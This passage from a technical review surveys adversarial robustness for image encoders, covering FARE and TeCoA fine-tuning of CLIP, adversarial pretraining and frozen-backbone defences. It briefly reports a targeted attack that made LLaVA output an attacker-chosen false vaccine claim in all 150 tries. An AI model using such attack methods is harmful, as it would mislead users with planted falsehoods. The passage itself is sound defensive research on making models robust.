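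A rough comparison between the two studies supports this. Both adversarially fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks of nearly 90 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ViT-B in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, which had only standard pretraining, reached 49.1% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, which was also adversarially trained on ImageNet, reached 58.2%. The architectures and training recipes differ, but the nine-point gap is close to the gain Hendrycks and colleagues got from adversarial pretraining. Adversarial pretraining can therefore improve final robustness as well as speed up fitting, at least when it adds many new images.

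### Making CLIP's image encoder robust after pretraining

Adversarial training from scratch on CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would be very expensive. *Robust CLIP* instead takes the finished image encoder $\phi_0$ and trains a copy $\phi$ to give attacked images the features that the original gave the clean ones:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

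The method, called FARE, needs neither labels nor captions. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with phrases naming the right ImageNet classes. That can distort the features of things that aren't among those classes. FARE avoids this because close features guarantee similar scores for every phrase $t$:

$$|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x), \psi(t))| \le \min\Big(\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2,$$

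where $\psi$ is CLIP's text encoder. The same inequality holds with an attacked image $x+\delta$ in place of $x$ on the fine-tuned side, so a small FARE loss also limits how much an attack can change the scores.

FARE makes two passes through ImageNet with a ten-step attack. It processes 0.02% as many images as CLIP's pretraining did and, including the attacks, uses about 0.2% as much computation. The table shows the average zero-shot accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The tests used the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

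| Image encoder | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points overall, but the drop varied widely by dataset. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images.

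FARE's small lead over TeCoA at 4/255 isn't meaningful. One of the 13 datasets has only two classes, and FARE scores almost exactly 50% on it with or without an attack, as a model that always gave the same answer might. Without that dataset, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE's real advantage at that budget is about seven more points of clean accuracy.

Since FARE's features stay close to CLIP's, developers can put the new encoder into a larger system without retraining anything else. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original encoder answered 74.5% correctly without an attack, 2.9% under attack at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it answered 68.3% correctly without an attack, 40.7% at 2/255 and 30.5% at 4/255. The original encoder's drop to 0.0% also strengthens the suspicion that Fox and colleagues'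 attack was weak, because a larger version of LLaVA seemed to keep 79.0% accuracy at 8/255 in their tests.

Attackers can also try to make LLaVA output a sentence of their choice, such as a false claim about vaccines. This worked in all 150 attempts at 2/255 with the original encoder, but never with FARE trained at 4/255, even when the attack was also at 4/255. The attack took 10,000 steps. A 500-step version was much less successful, so the shorter test would have made the original encoder look safer than it is.

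### Between pretraining and fitting

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP shares traits with both pretraining and fitting. Like pretraining, it changes the features before anyone has chosen a task, and one robust encoder can serve many applications. But it starts from a finished model and uses a tiny share of the original computation. CLIP learned to recognise so many kinds of object through pretraining on 400 million pairs, and FARE copies that ability by using the original features as its target. The robustness came from the adversarial loss, since the original encoder scored 0.0% at both budgets.

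But a short extra stage doesn't match long adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255, CLIP's ViT-L/14 reached 44.3% robust accuracy with TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet's labels. A much smaller ViT-B from Singh and colleagues reached 54.7% under the full AutoAttack after 250 passes of adversarial training.

Later methods make the fitting step more like pretraining. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their method as resuming CLIP's training with attacked images and a frozen text encoder. They trained on a million image-text pairs from the web using CLIP's contrastive loss, with the attacker perturbing all the images in a batch together. They report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets, with steady improvement as they added more pairs. Extra penalties keep the attacked images' features and predictions close to those for clean images and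 to the original CLIP's. The penalty on predictions mainly improved robustness, while the one on features mainly protected clean accuracy.

Other successors try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *LORE* (2025) adds an explicit constraint and lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports average gains over FARE of 2.5% in clean accuracy and 6.4% in robust accuracy at 1/255. Larger encoders did better on both measures, so model size seems to help once this stage includes adversarial training.

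*Robustness in Both Domains* applies FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder. This raised accuracy at identifying the topic of a news text from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. But when the attack used in training could turn one English word into another, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the encoder learned to ignore real differences in meaning. Forbidding such changes avoided most of the loss.

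Image encoders may lose useful detail in a similar way. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's features much less sensitive to slight random noise. This is partly the aim, but an encoder that ignores faint differences between pixels may also miss fine distinctions between images. The change helps for some purposes. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially trained encoders agreed more closely than the originals with people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third.

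### When the backbone must stay frozen

All these methods update the encoder's weights, but many developers can't do that. They may lack the computing power, or one copy of the encoder (the "backbone") may serve many tasks. They can still adversarially train a head on top of the frozen backbone.

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023), Hua, Gu and colleagues used adversarial training at 8/255 to adapt ViT-B and Swin-B networks to CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. A linear probe trained adversarially on features from standard ImageNet pretraining stayed below 5% robust accuracy on both datasets. The following table combines this result with others for linear probes on CIFAR-10, all under PGD at 8/255.

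| Pretraining | Ordinary linear probe | Adversarial linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | below 5% |
| Adversarial | 50.5% | 52.0% |

The 0.0% comes from Shafahi and colleagues' frozen CIFAR-100 features and the bottom row from Fan and colleagues' AdvCL. AdvCL had the advantage of pretraining on CIFAR-10 images, so the gap would be smaller for features from another dataset. Even so, training a linear head on adversarial examples can't add much robustness if the features are unstable. The head can give less weight to unstable features, but if almost every useful feature is unstable, there are few stable ones to use instead.

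Hua and colleagues also tried four methods that keep most of the pretrained weights fixed and train only a small subset of them or small additions. One of these methods, LoRA, learns a compact correction to some of the weight matrices. When applied to a standard model, none of the four exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, and adversarial full fine-tuning worked best. With an adversarially pretrained ViT-B, the order reversed, and LoRA averaged 50.7% over the two datasets compared with 44.2% for full fine-tuning. The fitting step therefore needs to change many weights only if pretraining has left the features fragile.

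Larger-scale pretraining didn't remove the need for adversarial pretraining. Hua and colleagues got no higher robust accuracy starting from CLIP than from a standard ImageNet model, and far lower robust accuracy than from an adversarially pretrained ImageNet model.

They also estimated how much of the final robustness came from each stage by repeating the fitting step on ordinary images and measuring how much survived. For a fully fine-tuned Swin-B on Caltech256, almost none did, so they attributed 99% of the final robustness to adversarial fine-tuning. That figure understates pretraining's contribution, because in every setting they tested, the same adversarial fine-tuning worked better from an adversarially pretrained model than from a standard one.

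Belousov and colleagues go further and call adversarial training fundamentally incompatible with frozen backbones. They argue that developers can't adversarially train the frozen image encoder of a vision-language model such as PaliGemma without retraining the whole system. *Robust CLIP* shows that this claim is too strong, because its encoder works inside LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model, although the VQAv2 score drops by about six points. But someone has to make the robust encoder first, and the developer has to be able to swap it in.

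Developers who can't replace the backbone can still alter images before they reach it. PGD at 3/255 cut a small DINOv2 classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 0.0%. The colour-reduction defence that Belousov and colleagues also tried on image retrieval raised accuracy to 89.0% when followed by blurring, but lowered accuracy on clean images by four points. Blurring alone raised accuracy under attack to 88.6%. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. Blurring is easy to include in the gradient calculation, so an informed attacker would probably make it much less effective. Belousov and colleagues tested informed attacks on the colour-reduction method and report that it remained effective.
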